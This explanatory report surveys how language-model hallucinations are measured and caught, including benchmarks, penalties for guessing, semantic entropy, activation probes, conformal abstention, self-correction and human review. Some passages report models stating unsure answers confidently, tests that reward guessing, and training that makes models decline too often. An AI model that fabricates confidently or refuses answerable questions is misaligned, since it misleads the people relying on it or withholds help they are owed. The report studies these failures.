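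Contamination occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data, so the model can repeat memorised answers. Artificial Analysis keeps most of its questions private and compares scores on the private and public ones. When it launched the new edition, average net scores on the two sets differed by only 0.2 points across 86 models. Presumably none of those models could have trained on the new public questions yet, so the comparison mainly shows that the two sets are equally difficult. If models later do much better on the public set, that will be a sign of contamination.

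Researchers have counted different things as "hallucination". *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) examined 91 papers, all from five leading conferences and with the word in their titles, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but 4 said their own work had done so.

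Kim and colleagues propose dividing confident errors by whether the model can answer the same question correctly under different prompts or settings. If some rewording, instruction or randomness setting produces the right answer without adding hints, they call the error a semantic illusion. If none does, they call it a confabulation, a narrower use of the word than NIST's. The term "semantic illusion" comes from an old psychology experiment in which many people, asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, answered "two" although they knew that it was Noah.

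The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Kim and colleagues tested 14 published methods on two models and found that attempts to correct errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. A developer who measures only total errors could therefore adopt a method that removes semantic illusions but does nothing for a product whose errors are mostly confabulations. Methods for detecting hallucinations also flagged answers that expressed uncertainty more often than they flagged confident errors. That is close to the opposite of what users need, since an answer that begins "I'm not sure" already carries a warning.

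The test has weaknesses of its own. Kim and colleagues used up to 30 rewordings of each question, and a model that guesses often enough will sometimes be right. If a question asks for the month of someone's birth and the model picks a month at random each time, the chance of at least one correct answer in 30 attempts is

1 − (11/12)³⁰ ≈ 93%

Real guesses are less random than this, but for the typical semantic illusion in the study, the model answered correctly on only about one rewording in six or seven. That is weak evidence that it "knows" the answer. The study also labels a question as expressed uncertainty if the model never gets it right but admits doubt in at least one version. A user who asked the original version and got a confident false answer was still misled, but the label doesn't show this.

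### Scoring the answer or scoring the steps

Most reasoning tests compare a model's final answer with the correct one. This is easy and objective, but it gives full marks to a faulty method that happens to produce the right answer. For example, crossing out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but the same method turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong.

Step-level scoring checks each line of the working. It would catch a right answer reached by a wrong method, such as crossing out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4, and it would show where a long calculation went wrong. It also counts errors per step rather than per answer. Suppose a model solves 100 problems in ten steps each, and in 20 of them it makes one wrong step that leads to a wrong answer. The model has got 20% of its answers wrong but only 2% of its steps, and its developer could report either figure as its error rate.

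Grading steps is harder than grading answers. A solution can follow a valid route that the grader didn't expect, and graders have to decide whether a mistake counts if the model later corrects it. The score also covers only the written working, which can omit what determined the answer, as the experiments with planted hints showed. Scoring the final answer is enough for someone who only needs a correct total, but a tax office that has to justify its calculation also needs the steps to be right.

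A third approach is to build small worlds in which a program can look up every fact. *HalluWorld* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) does this with grid-based puzzle rooms, chess positions and records of command-line sessions. The program works out the correct answer from the state of the world, so the researchers can vary what they show the model and generate new worlds that no model has memorised. In chess, they start from real puzzle positions and play 14 random legal moves before asking anything.

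The puzzle rooms contain objects, doors, fire, floods and pressure plates. Some of the 839 questions are about what is visible now, and others are about what the model saw in earlier rooms or what will happen after an action. For some questions, the right answer is that the model can't tell. The table gives the share of wrong answers for four of the 15 configurations tested.

| Model | Overall | What is visible | What it saw earlier | What will happen | What can't be known |
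|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.4% | 5.9% | 25.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.9% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 20.1% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 1.7% | 3.8% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 5.4% | 6.2% | 47.4% | 1.9% |

Liu and colleagues call all of these errors hallucinations, but wrong predictions about what will happen are mostly reasoning errors. These barely show in the overall rates. Kimi K2.6's overall rate of 9.3% looks tolerable, but it got nearly half of the predictions wrong.

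Reasoning made Opus better at interpreting the current state of a room but worse at predicting what would happen there. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. One possible reason is that the harder prediction levels include notice-boards with false information. The models are supposed to rely on what they have observed, but Liu and colleagues found that they consistently trusted the notices instead. The 20% to 25% error rates may therefore partly measure how readily the models trust false notices.

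The controlled worlds are also simpler than real work. In the puzzle rooms, the best models almost never claimed to know something unknowable. But models struggled to judge when to abstain in the command-line sessions, where the relevant facts are contained in tens of thousands of characters of output. These sessions come from real software tasks, so they are a better guide to how an agent will behave.

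### Making guesses expensive

Tests can reduce a model's errors only indirectly, by changing what developers train the model to do. If a test counts only right answers, a wrong guess scores the same as an abstention. Kalai and colleagues argue that tests should instead penalise a confident error more than an abstention, as some school exams do.

A confidence target makes this precise. The instructions state a threshold t, and the test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and minus t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

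p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering is worthwhile if this is greater than zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0, which simplifies to p > t. So the model does better to answer when its confidence is above t and abstain when it is below.

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0 | 60 | 50 | 0 |
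| 50% | 1 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| 75% | 3 | −30 | 20 | 0 |
| 90% | 9 | −210 | −40 | 0 |

AA-Omniscience's net score corresponds to the row with a 50% target. Models A and B tie when a wrong answer loses half a point, which corresponds to a target of one third, and B does better at any higher target. At 90%, a model that never answers scores higher than both. This comparison is a little unfair, because A and B would presumably abstain more if the instructions stated the nine-point penalty, so the test has to state the target in the question.

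The rule rewards a model for acting on its confidence, but it doesn't make that confidence accurate. Suppose a model estimates that it is 90% likely to be right when the true figure is 60%. If the target t is 75%, it will answer and lose an average of 0.6 points per answer. Training on this score could teach the model to lower its estimates, if its internal signals distinguish the questions it knows from those it doesn't. Someone also has to choose t, and it should be different for a pharmacist than for a quiz player.

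Hallucination tests that penalise guessing already exist, but Kalai and colleagues argue that one good test has little effect against hundreds that reward guessing, so the main scoreboards have to change. Artificial Analysis has partly done this. Its general index of model ability gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the share of non-hallucinations, which is 1 minus the hallucination rate. Model A would earn 6 + 1.25 = 7.25 points from these two measures and model B would earn 5 + 4 = 9, so the index favours the more cautious model. But a model that always abstains would still earn 5 points.

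Artificial Analysis has also started to penalise invented facts in longer work. Its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has 120 tasks with detailed marking criteria. Artificial Analysis gives no credit for a document that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every criterion. This is closer than a separate trivia test to how a client would judge the work, though it depends on judges noticing the false statement.

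### What abstaining costs

A model that abstains more will lose some right answers, because some of its guesses would have been correct. How many it loses depends on which questions it declines to answer. Suppose a well-calibrated model is given 100 questions and has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, a 60% chance on another 30 and a 10% chance on the remaining 30.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
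|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 59 | 41 | 0 |
| Answer above 50% confidence | 56 | 14 | 30 |
| Answer above 75% confidence | 38 | 2 | 60 |

The first 30 abstentions prevent 27 errors and lose 3 right answers. The next 30 prevent only 12 errors and lose 18 right answers. A developer can therefore remove many errors while losing few right answers by stopping the guesses least likely to be right, but bringing the error rate close to zero makes the model much less useful.

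OpenAI's 2025 comparison of two small models on SimpleQA suggests that a model can avoid many errors by abstaining more often, while losing few right answers. Kalai and colleagues report that the older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. Per 100 questions, the newer model made 49 fewer errors and gave 2 fewer right answers. The two-point difference in accuracy means little, because OpenAI's earlier figure for o4-mini was four points lower.

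o4-mini would have ranked higher on an accuracy leaderboard. The newer model was still wrong in more than half of the answers it gave, 26 out of 48, and its net score was −4. The comparison shows that errors can fall substantially with little loss of accuracy. But because the two models differ in much more than their willingness to abstain, it can't show how much of the reduction came from a change in scoring or training.

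More controlled training experiments give mixed results. In the tool-use tests described earlier, the honesty training in *The Reasoning Trap* reduced fabrication but lowered the model's score on tool tasks by about a quarter. The models in *StateAlign*, which were trained on situations where declining was only sometimes correct, fabricated less and also did better on tool tasks. Both experiments used small models and tested fabricated tool use instead of factual recall. They suggest that any loss in task performance depends heavily on the training examples, and that a model trained only on examples where it should decline will decline too often.

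### Do old findings still hold?

Many of the best-known failures of language models have faded. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, repeated 50 widely cited experiments on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend across the models' release dates. They called a finding expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026.

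By that standard, 22 of the 50 findings had expired, 17 had weakened, 8 persisted and 3 had become stronger. The expired findings include miscounting letters and overlooking facts in the middle of a long input, both real problems for the models discussed earlier. The findings on invented package names and hallucinations in niche subjects had only weakened.

The finding that language models often invent references is also out of date. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews, and 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, and found that they rarely invented references, although some still did. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, describes the rate of invented references in the most capable models as at or near zero.

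Queen and Zou published this work on their own website on 2 November 2026, without peer review. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, which summarises a report in *Nature*, mentions the lack of review. Turner defends the decision, arguing that months of review would have made the results stale. That is a fair point, but outside reviewers might have questioned a weakness in the design. Some of the original prompts had been public for nearly four years, and developers knew about the most famous failures. A model could have learned to handle those prompts, or that type of question, without becoming equally reliable elsewhere.

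HalluHard gives some reason for this concern. Its research questions are about more obscure papers than a short literature review usually needs, and GPT-5.2 often gave faulty references when answering them without search. GPT-5.2 is older than the newest models in the retest, so the two results don't contradict each other. But "rarely invents references" is safest to read as applying to ordinary requests on well-covered topics.

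The retest also doesn't show why the models improved. Between 2023 and 2026, developers used more data, trained models to reason and gave many of them search, while tests that penalise guessing were only beginning to spread. To isolate the effect of evaluation, a developer would have to train the same base model twice, once for accuracy alone and once with a penalty for wrong answers, and compare the two on questions neither had seen. In the retest, models acting as judges favoured their own writing more than before, which is a reason for caution when models grade such tests.

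Invented references in scientific papers have become more common. An audit of 2.47 million biomedical papers in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, found that fabricated references rose from about 4 per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in the first seven weeks of 2026 (The Decoder, *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*). *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), which covers preprints as well as biomedical papers, conservatively estimates that there were 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025.

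The two audits report very different rates of fabricated references. Topaz's team flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references, or about 0.004%. Yin's figure for one year is about 0.13% of all 111 million references in that audit, more than 30 times as high. Different collections of papers and different rules for calling a reference fabricated may explain part of the gap. The Lancet team counted a reference only if its title appeared in none of four large databases. Both audits found a sharp rise, which is better evidence than either total. The Lancet team suspects language models but doesn't rule out other causes, such as more activity by paper mills (businesses that sell fake research papers).

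Fake references can increase even as models improve. Papers typically take 100 to 200 days to appear, and Topaz points out that many researchers use older models. The total also depends on how many references models write. A model that invents 55% of its references would produce 55 fakes if people used it for 100 references, while a successor that invents 1% would produce 100 fakes if people used it for 10,000.

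## Can automatic checks catch errors before anyone relies on them?

Automatic checks catch many errors, but which ones they catch depends on what they compare the output with. Calculators, test suites and proof checkers are the most reliable, but they only work for calculations, code and formal mathematics. Programs that compare a claim with its source work on far more kinds of text, and they detect invented references more easily than misread ones. Checks that use only the model itself apply to almost any question, but they miss falsehoods that the model produces consistently.

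A verifier is a program or model that checks a language model's output. Unlike a benchmark, it must usually check an answer without a correct one for comparison. It runs before the reader sees the text, so the system can still correct, flag or withhold a bad answer.

### Asking the same question ten times

A model that never learned a fact tends to give a different answer each time it is asked, as DeepSeek-V3 did when it produced three birthdays for Adam Kalai. Semantic entropy measures how much the answers vary in meaning. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), by Farquhar and colleagues at Oxford, made the method widely known. It builds on a 2023 paper by some of the same researchers.

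A program asks the model the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. It then groups the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" count as one answer. The program compares each new answer with the existing groups and starts a new group if it fits none of them, as *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes. Two answers belong together only if each implies the other. "He was born on 15 June" implies "He was born in June", but not the reverse, so the program puts them in separate groups.

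Finally, the program calculates the entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread over the groups:

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …)

Here p₁ is the share of answers in group 1, p₂ the share in group 2, and so on.

| Ten answers to one question | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All have the same meaning | −(1 × ln 1) | 0 |
| Groups of 7, 2 and 1 | −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) | 0.80 |
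| Ten different meanings | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | 2.30 |

The three birthdays form three groups of one, so their entropy is ln 3, or about 1.10, the highest possible for three answers.

Researchers calculate the score in different ways. *HalluScan* (2026) counts answers, as above, but divides the entropy by its highest possible value, so groups of 7, 2 and 1 would score 0.80 ÷ 2.30, or 0.35. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, weights each answer by the probability that the model gave it. If ten answers split evenly into two groups, counting gives an entropy of 0.69, but if the model puts 90% of the probability on one group, weighting gives 0.33. Two papers that report results for "semantic entropy" may therefore have tested somewhat different detectors.

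Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of models and question sets, including trivia, biomedicine and school mathematics. They measured how often a randomly chosen wrong answer had a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. This measure, the AUROC, is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a version based only on wording. The models, such as Llama 2, are now old, but the result shows that disagreement between a model's answers helps predict errors.

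The method can detect both invented facts and faulty reasoning, because wrong calculations also tend to vary between attempts. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two Ds in "DEEPSEEK" on some attempts and three on others, so semantic entropy would have flagged the question. The method requires generating ten answers instead of one and making up to 45 comparisons between them. All these tests used benchmark questions, so they don't show how many errors the method would stop from reaching users of a live product.

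### A falsehood that repeats

If a popular misconception appears often enough in the training text, a model may repeat it in all ten answers. These answers form a single group with an entropy of zero, just as ten correct answers about Paris would. Taking more samples doesn't help, because the model will repeat the misconception in those too.

Huang's (2026) review of 116 works, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, points out that agreement among one model's answers is weaker evidence than agreement with a well-sourced outside record. *HalluScan* interprets low entropy as "suggesting factual grounding", which is too generous because a model can give the same wrong answer ten times.

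Newer methods try to fill this gap with information that the grouping discards. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) also uses the probabilities of individual tokens, since a model may give the same answer ten times while assigning it a fairly low probability each time. However, it acknowledges that consistently confident hallucinations are still hard to identify. *Semantic Energy* (2025) uses the raw scores that a model computes before converting them into probabilities. It reports an AUROC more than 13% better than that of semantic entropy in cases where semantic entropy indicates confidence. But when every answer falls into one group, semantic entropy is always zero and can do no better than chance, so a detector that improves on it by that much could still be weak.

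In one setting, Kim and colleagues found that detectors based on uncertainty missed 50.4% of confabulations, which they define as confident errors that persist however the question is worded. Farquhar and colleagues use the same word for arbitrary answers that change from one attempt to the next, which are the errors semantic entropy catches best. Kim and colleagues found consistency checks more useful against errors that disappear under some rewordings, as one would expect, since the answers to those questions vary.

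### Reading the model's activations

How confident a model sounds is a poor guide to how certain it is. In July 2026, Anthropic reported "a surprising number of cases" in which Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Kim and colleagues likewise found that detectors based on a model's stated confidence were the worst at detecting confabulations.

A probe looks inside the model instead. A language model processes text in many layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, which researchers call activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a weight and adds up the results:

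score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

The h values are the activations. Researchers choose the weights w and the constant b by training the probe on answers they have already labelled true or false, so that a suitable threshold on the score separates the two groups as well as possible. The calculation takes so little computation that it can run while the model is still writing.

The errors a probe can detect depend on the labels used to train it. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes semantic entropy probes, which predict from a model's internal state how much its answers would vary. They retain much of the detection quality of repeated sampling without having to generate those answers. But a probe trained to predict variation won't necessarily flag a falsehood that the model always repeats.

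*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on labels from outside the model. A second language model searched the web to determine which names, dates and citations in long answers were invented. On Llama-3.3-70B, the probes had an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. They also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems, although they had been trained only to detect invented names and similar details. Activations may therefore carry signals about both fabricated facts and faulty reasoning.

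The comparison by Kim and colleagues supports this. Among detectors based on uncertainty, those that read activations were the best at finding confabulations, which is where repeated sampling is weakest. Methods with access to outside knowledge did better still at correcting confabulations, since a signal that an answer is probably wrong doesn't provide the right one.

A probe can also learn to detect something other than falsehood. If most false statements in the training set contain the word "not", the probe may learn to detect negation. Huang recommends testing for this with matched statements whose labels are reversed, and with paraphrases that preserve the fact. Probes also need access to the model's activations, so a company that uses a commercial model through an ordinary interface can't build one. Each probe is specific to the model it was trained on, so a developer has to train new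 probes for the next release.

Some researchers also change the activations to make answers more truthful. In one experiment that Huang cites, this raised the share of a small Llama model's answers that were both true and informative from 30.5% to 42.3%. But the model got worse at predicting ordinary web text, which suggests the change damaged other abilities.

### What a flag is worth

Even a fairly accurate detector can raise more false alarms than true ones, because most claims are true. Suppose a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are false. A detector flags 80% of the false claims (its sensitivity) and does not flag 90% of the true ones (its specificity). The second column shows the same detector on a better model, with only 10 false claims.

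| | 50 of 1,000 claims false | 10 of 1,000 claims false |
|---|---|---|
| False claims flagged | 40 | 8 |
| False claims missed | 10 | 2 |
| True claims flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 30% | 7% |

In the first case, the detector flags 135 claims and is wrong about 95 of them. It is still useful, because only 10 of the 865 unflagged claims are false. A reader who relied only on unflagged claims would see an error rate of about 1.2% instead of 5%. But as the model improves, a smaller share of the flagged claims are actually false, even though the detector hasn't changed.

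For 80% of its flags to be correct in the first case, the detector could flag only 10 true claims, which would require a specificity of about 99%. A developer can increase specificity by raising the threshold for a flag, but the detector will then miss more false claims.

Another option is to run web searches only for the flagged claims. A company that can't afford to search for all 1,000 claims might be able to afford 135 searches, which could clear most of the 95 true claims that were flagged. The 10 false claims that the detector missed would still not get a second check.

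### A guarantee, with a condition

Conformal abstention uses such a score to decide when a model should decline to answer, and comes with a mathematical guarantee. Yadkori and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied the method to language models in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (2024), using the agreement between repeated answers as the score.

A simple version starts with 999 questions whose correct answers the developer knows. The model attempts all of them, and the developer records each answer's score and whether it was right. The developer then picks the least strict threshold at which the model gives no more than 49 wrong answers and abstains from the rest. The calculation adds one further error, as if the next question were certain to go wrong:

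(49 + 1) ÷ (999 + 1) = 5%

The chance that the next user receives a wrong answer is then at most 5%. This guarantee holds even if the model is poor or the score is badly calibrated.

It does require the new question to be exchangeable with the 999, meaning that every order of the 1,000 questions is equally likely. This assumption fails if the developer calibrates the system on tax questions in March and users ask about a new tax law in June. It also fails if attackers choose questions they know the system gets wrong. Experiments that randomly split one benchmark into calibration and test questions satisfy the assumption by design, so they are weak evidence about a live product, where users' questions change.

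The 5% is also an average over all questions. If nine in ten questions are about common drugs and have a 1% chance of a wrong answer, the average would still be 5% even if questions about rare drugs had a 41% chance. A patient with a rare disease would then get little protection.

The limit is also a percentage of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. If the system answers only a fifth of the questions, a 5% limit allows a quarter of its answers to be wrong.

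If the score is a poor guide to correctness, the guarantee still holds, but the system becomes less useful. Suppose the score measures agreement, and the model gives the same false answer every time on 60 of the 999 questions. Those 60 answers get the highest possible score, so any threshold that accepts the most consistent answers accepts all 60, which is more than the 49 errors allowed. The system can then meet the guarantee only by declining every question.

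Withholding a whole answer can discard correct information. Huang notes that if a document gives a meeting's location but not its date, an answer with only the location is more useful than a refusal. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) presents a method that instead removes only the least certain claims from an answer. On factual questions and mathematics problems, the method could guarantee that 80% to 90% of answers were correct while retaining most of the original text. An answer counts as correct if a reference judgment supports every remaining claim, so errors in those judgments also affect the guarantee.

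### Asking the model to correct itself

The simplest check is to ask a model to review its own answer, but this worked badly with 2023 models. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Illinois, asked models to find problems in their answers and then write improved ones. GPT-4's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On multiple-choice common-sense questions, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round.

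Some earlier papers had reported large gains from self-correction. The DeepMind and Illinois team found that these experiments had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The model never saw the answers, but it kept its correct solutions and got another attempt at the wrong ones. Under these conditions, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on the mathematics problems. Real users can't do this because they don't have the correct answers.

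Reviewing an accurate model's answers can lower its accuracy, because it has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to fix. If the model gets 950 of 1,000 problems right, a review that fixes 40% of the wrong answers but spoils 4% of the right ones will correct 20 answers and introduce 38 new errors. Huang recommends that researchers report corrections and new errors separately, since overall accuracy would show only a small decline.

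Models trained to reason are better at correcting their own mistakes. During training, DeepSeek rewarded its R1 models for correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems, which a program could check. The models learned to write longer solutions and go back over earlier steps, and their accuracy rose sharply. They therefore received outside feedback during training, which the 2023 models lacked, though the finished models work without it.

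Ken Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) suggests that ordinary models had part of this ability but seldom used it. Tsui tested 14 models that had no reasoning training, using errors they could correct in a user's message. When the same errors appeared in a model's own earlier text, the models failed to correct them 64.5% of the time on average. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced these failures by 89%. Reasoning training may work partly because it makes such pauses common.

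Reasoning models may benefit less from reviewing their answers than the length of their solutions suggests. In *First Try Matters* (2025), Kang and colleagues analysed what eight reasoning models wrote after first reaching an answer, using five sets of mathematics problems. This text mostly confirmed the answer and rarely changed it. Training on examples with more of this reflection improved accuracy, mainly because the first answer was more often right. Reasoning models therefore seem to avoid errors before reaching an answer more than they correct them afterwards.

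None of this helps much with facts that a model never learned. Steven Schwartz's question to ChatGPT about the Varghese case was such a self-check, and it failed. Chain-of-Verification, another method from 2023, is meant to make the second look more independent. The model writes questions to test its draft, answers them separately and then revises the draft. This can expose inconsistencies, but as Huang notes, the answers still come from the same model's knowledge. Any gain on factual questions is likely to be larger when the model can search before revising.

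### Checking claims against sources

A citation resolver checks whether a cited work exists. It looks up the identifier or title in a registry and compares the title, authors and year with those in the citation. The comparison is necessary because a model can attach a genuine identifier to an invented title. This check would have caught every invented decision in *Mata v. Avianca*, and it can run on a very large scale. The *Lancet* audit checked 97.1 million references in much this way after the papers were published, but the journals could have run a similar check before accepting them.

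A resolver can't detect a false description of a real source. Going by HalluHard's figures for GPT-5.2 on research questions, a perfect resolver could have caught at most 37% of the failed claims when the model answered without search, and at most 12% when it used search.

To catch the rest, a program has to read the source and check each claim against it, as HalluHard's judge did. Even with the full text, that judge's verdicts differed from those of human graders on about one claim in eight.

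A false claim can also pass this check. Huang gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. A chatbot that named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor after he had left office could have cited an old news page, and its answer would have passed. Comparing several sources helps only if they are independent, since five pages may all derive from the same article.

Checkers can correct claims as well as flag them, but the corrected text may no longer answer the original question. Huang compares two editing programs, EFEC and RARR, given the same drafts and retrieved evidence. On one set of factual questions, EFEC raised the support score, which measures how well sources support the text, by 12.9 points, and RARR raised it by 8.0. But EFEC fully preserved the intended meaning of only 16% of the drafts, compared with 90% for RARR. A developer who compared only the support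 scores would have chosen EFEC.

A program can also raise the share of claims that are supported by deleting claims. If eight of an answer's ten claims are supported and the program keeps only the four safest, the supported share rises from 80% to 100%, but half of the supported information is lost. Developers therefore need to report how much of an answer remains after the check.

Source checks mainly catch fabricated facts. They check claims one at a time, so they can miss a reasoning error in how the claims fit together, such as Gemini's mistake about dates in its answer on small boats. Companies need to know how many false claims reach their users with and without the checker, and agreement with human graders on a benchmark doesn't measure that.

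### Calculators, tests and proof checkers

Some outputs can be checked against an exact standard, so the verifier doesn't have to estimate whether they are correct. A calculator would have caught the wrong dose in the earlier example, and it catches errors the model makes consistently just as well as occasional ones.

*PAL* (Gao and colleagues, 2022) measured how much exact arithmetic helps. OpenAI's Codex model solved school mathematics problems either by writing out its reasoning or by writing a short program for a computer to run. The programs raised accuracy from 65.6% to 72.0%. With much larger numbers in the problems, accuracy fell to 23.1% for written reasoning but only to 61.2% for programs. Codex is obsolete, but its remaining errors illustrate a lasting limit, which is that exact arithmetic can't fix a calculation the model has set up wrongly. If the model reads the patient's weight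 as 26 kilograms instead of 62, the calculator will give a dose of 390 milligrams instead of 930.

Unit tests are the usual check for code. They run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They detect reasoning errors and often expose invented packages and functions, because code that relies on these fails to run. Software companies already run unit tests routinely, so they have the longest record of everyday use of all these checks. But passing them only shows that the code works on the cases they include.

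*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added about 80 times as many tests to 164 programming problems from a popular benchmark. GPT-4 had solved 88.4% of the problems according to the original tests but 76.2% according to the larger set, so roughly one in seven of the programs that passed the original tests was wrong. A model that writes its own tests may be even less reliable as a checker, because the same misunderstanding of the task can affect both the code and the tests.

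A proof checker can verify a statement for every case it covers, not just the cases someone chose to check. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, the author writes a statement and its proof in formal notation. A small program checks that each step follows from the rules of logic, the definitions and earlier proved results. If the proof passes and relies on no extra assumptions, the statement holds, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof.

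That certificate covers only the formal statement, which may not mean what its author intended. Suppose a bank wants to prove that no payment can overdraw an account, and a model represents money as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 200 − 300 is 0. It is then easy to prove that the balance never falls below zero, and Lean will rightly accept the proof, but the bank can still pay out £300 from an account that contains £200.

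In one of the best-known successes of this approach, two Google DeepMind systems together solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean after people had translated the problems into formal notation by hand. If a model does the translation, somebody still has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

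Ordinary text rarely has such a standard, but some business rules do. Amazon sells a service that translates a company's policies into logical rules and checks a chatbot's answers against them. Such a tool could catch a chatbot misstating a refund rule if the translation is right. Amazon claims "up to 99%" verification accuracy, but this is a vendor's best case and doesn't measure how many wrong answers the service prevents for a typical customer.

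### Anthropic's financial reports

An automatic checker can test numbers and citations together. The Brazilian business magazine Exame (2026) reports that Anthropic published results from such a test when it launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Models wrote financial reports, and the checker examined every number and citation. A report failed if it contained even one invented item. According to Exame, Opus 5.5 passed 16 of 18 attempts and earlier models passed none.

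This rule is strict because a long report has many chances to fail. If each report contained 50 figures and errors were independent, a pass rate of 16 in 18 would mean about one invented figure in 400. Under the same assumptions, a model that invented one figure in 20 would pass only about 8% of the time. So the earlier models' failures don't mean that their reports were mostly false.

Eighteen attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. If the attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a true pass rate from about 65% to 99%. Anthropic tested its own product, and the article gives no error rate for the checker. The checker graded the reports rather than filtering them for customers, so the result is evidence about the model and doesn't show how well such a checker would protect readers.

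Results are weaker on an independent benchmark of a different financial task. Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology* reports that, as of November 2026, Opus 5.5 had an accuracy of 67.85% on the kind of research questions financial analysts answer. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 69.47%. The two tests measure different things. A report could pass a check on every number and citation and still compare one company's quarterly revenue with another's annual revenue.

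## Does human review catch the errors that remain?

Human reviewers can catch errors that automatic checks miss, such as a comparison of quarterly revenue with annual revenue. But in controlled studies, people accept many of an AI system's wrong answers, sometimes after answering correctly on their own. They do better when they read the underlying sources than when they read the model's explanation. As models produce more text, people have less time to read either.

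### Approving an action and checking a claim

People use "human oversight" to mean either deciding whether an action may go ahead, as with the approval gates described earlier, or checking whether a statement is true. For a payment, checking means opening the invoice.

A reviewer needs time, enough expertise to recognise a mistake, access to the sources, and the authority to reject the output. A pharmacist who spots a wrong dose but can't stop the prescription hasn't protected the patient. Someone can also have all four and still not check, like Peter LoDuca, who signed the brief in *Mata v. Avianca* without checking the cases it cited.

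Access to sources matters most for the errors that are hardest to see. *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) interviewed US public defenders, who represent people who can't afford a lawyer. One said that AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis wrote text that "sounds reasonable" but often cited real cases for principles they do not support. The lawyer discovered this by reading the cases, and a reviewer who read only the answer would have had no reason to object.

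### Reading everything or only the flagged claims

In the earlier example, a model made 1,000 claims, 50 of which were false. A detector flagged 135 of the claims, including 40 of the false ones. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of the false claims she reads.

| Plan | Claims read | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| One reviewer reads everything | 1,000 | 30 | 20 |
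| One reviewer reads the flagged claims | 135 | 24 | 26 |
| Two reviewers each read the flagged claims | 270 | about 34 | about 16 |

At two minutes per claim, a reviewer needs about 33 hours to read every claim and four and a half hours to read only the flagged ones. Reading the unflagged claims takes the other 29 hours and catches only six more errors. A company could instead pay a second person to reread the flagged claims, which takes another four and a half hours and leaves fewer errors than having one person read every claim.

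The last row assumes that the second reviewer catches 60% of the errors the first one missed. This is optimistic, because an error that looks right to one trained reader will often look right to another. If both miss exactly the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 26 errors remain.

The 60% catch rate is also an assumption, and real rates change with workload. A reviewer with 1,000 claims to read will probably check each one less carefully than a reviewer with 135. If she catches less than 48% of the errors when she reads everything, she will leave more than 26, which is worse than reading only the flagged claims at 60%. Reviewers also reject true claims by mistake. If she rejects 2% of the true claims she reads, she will lose 19 by reading everything and about 2 by reading only the flagged claims.

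### Doctors who receive wrong advice

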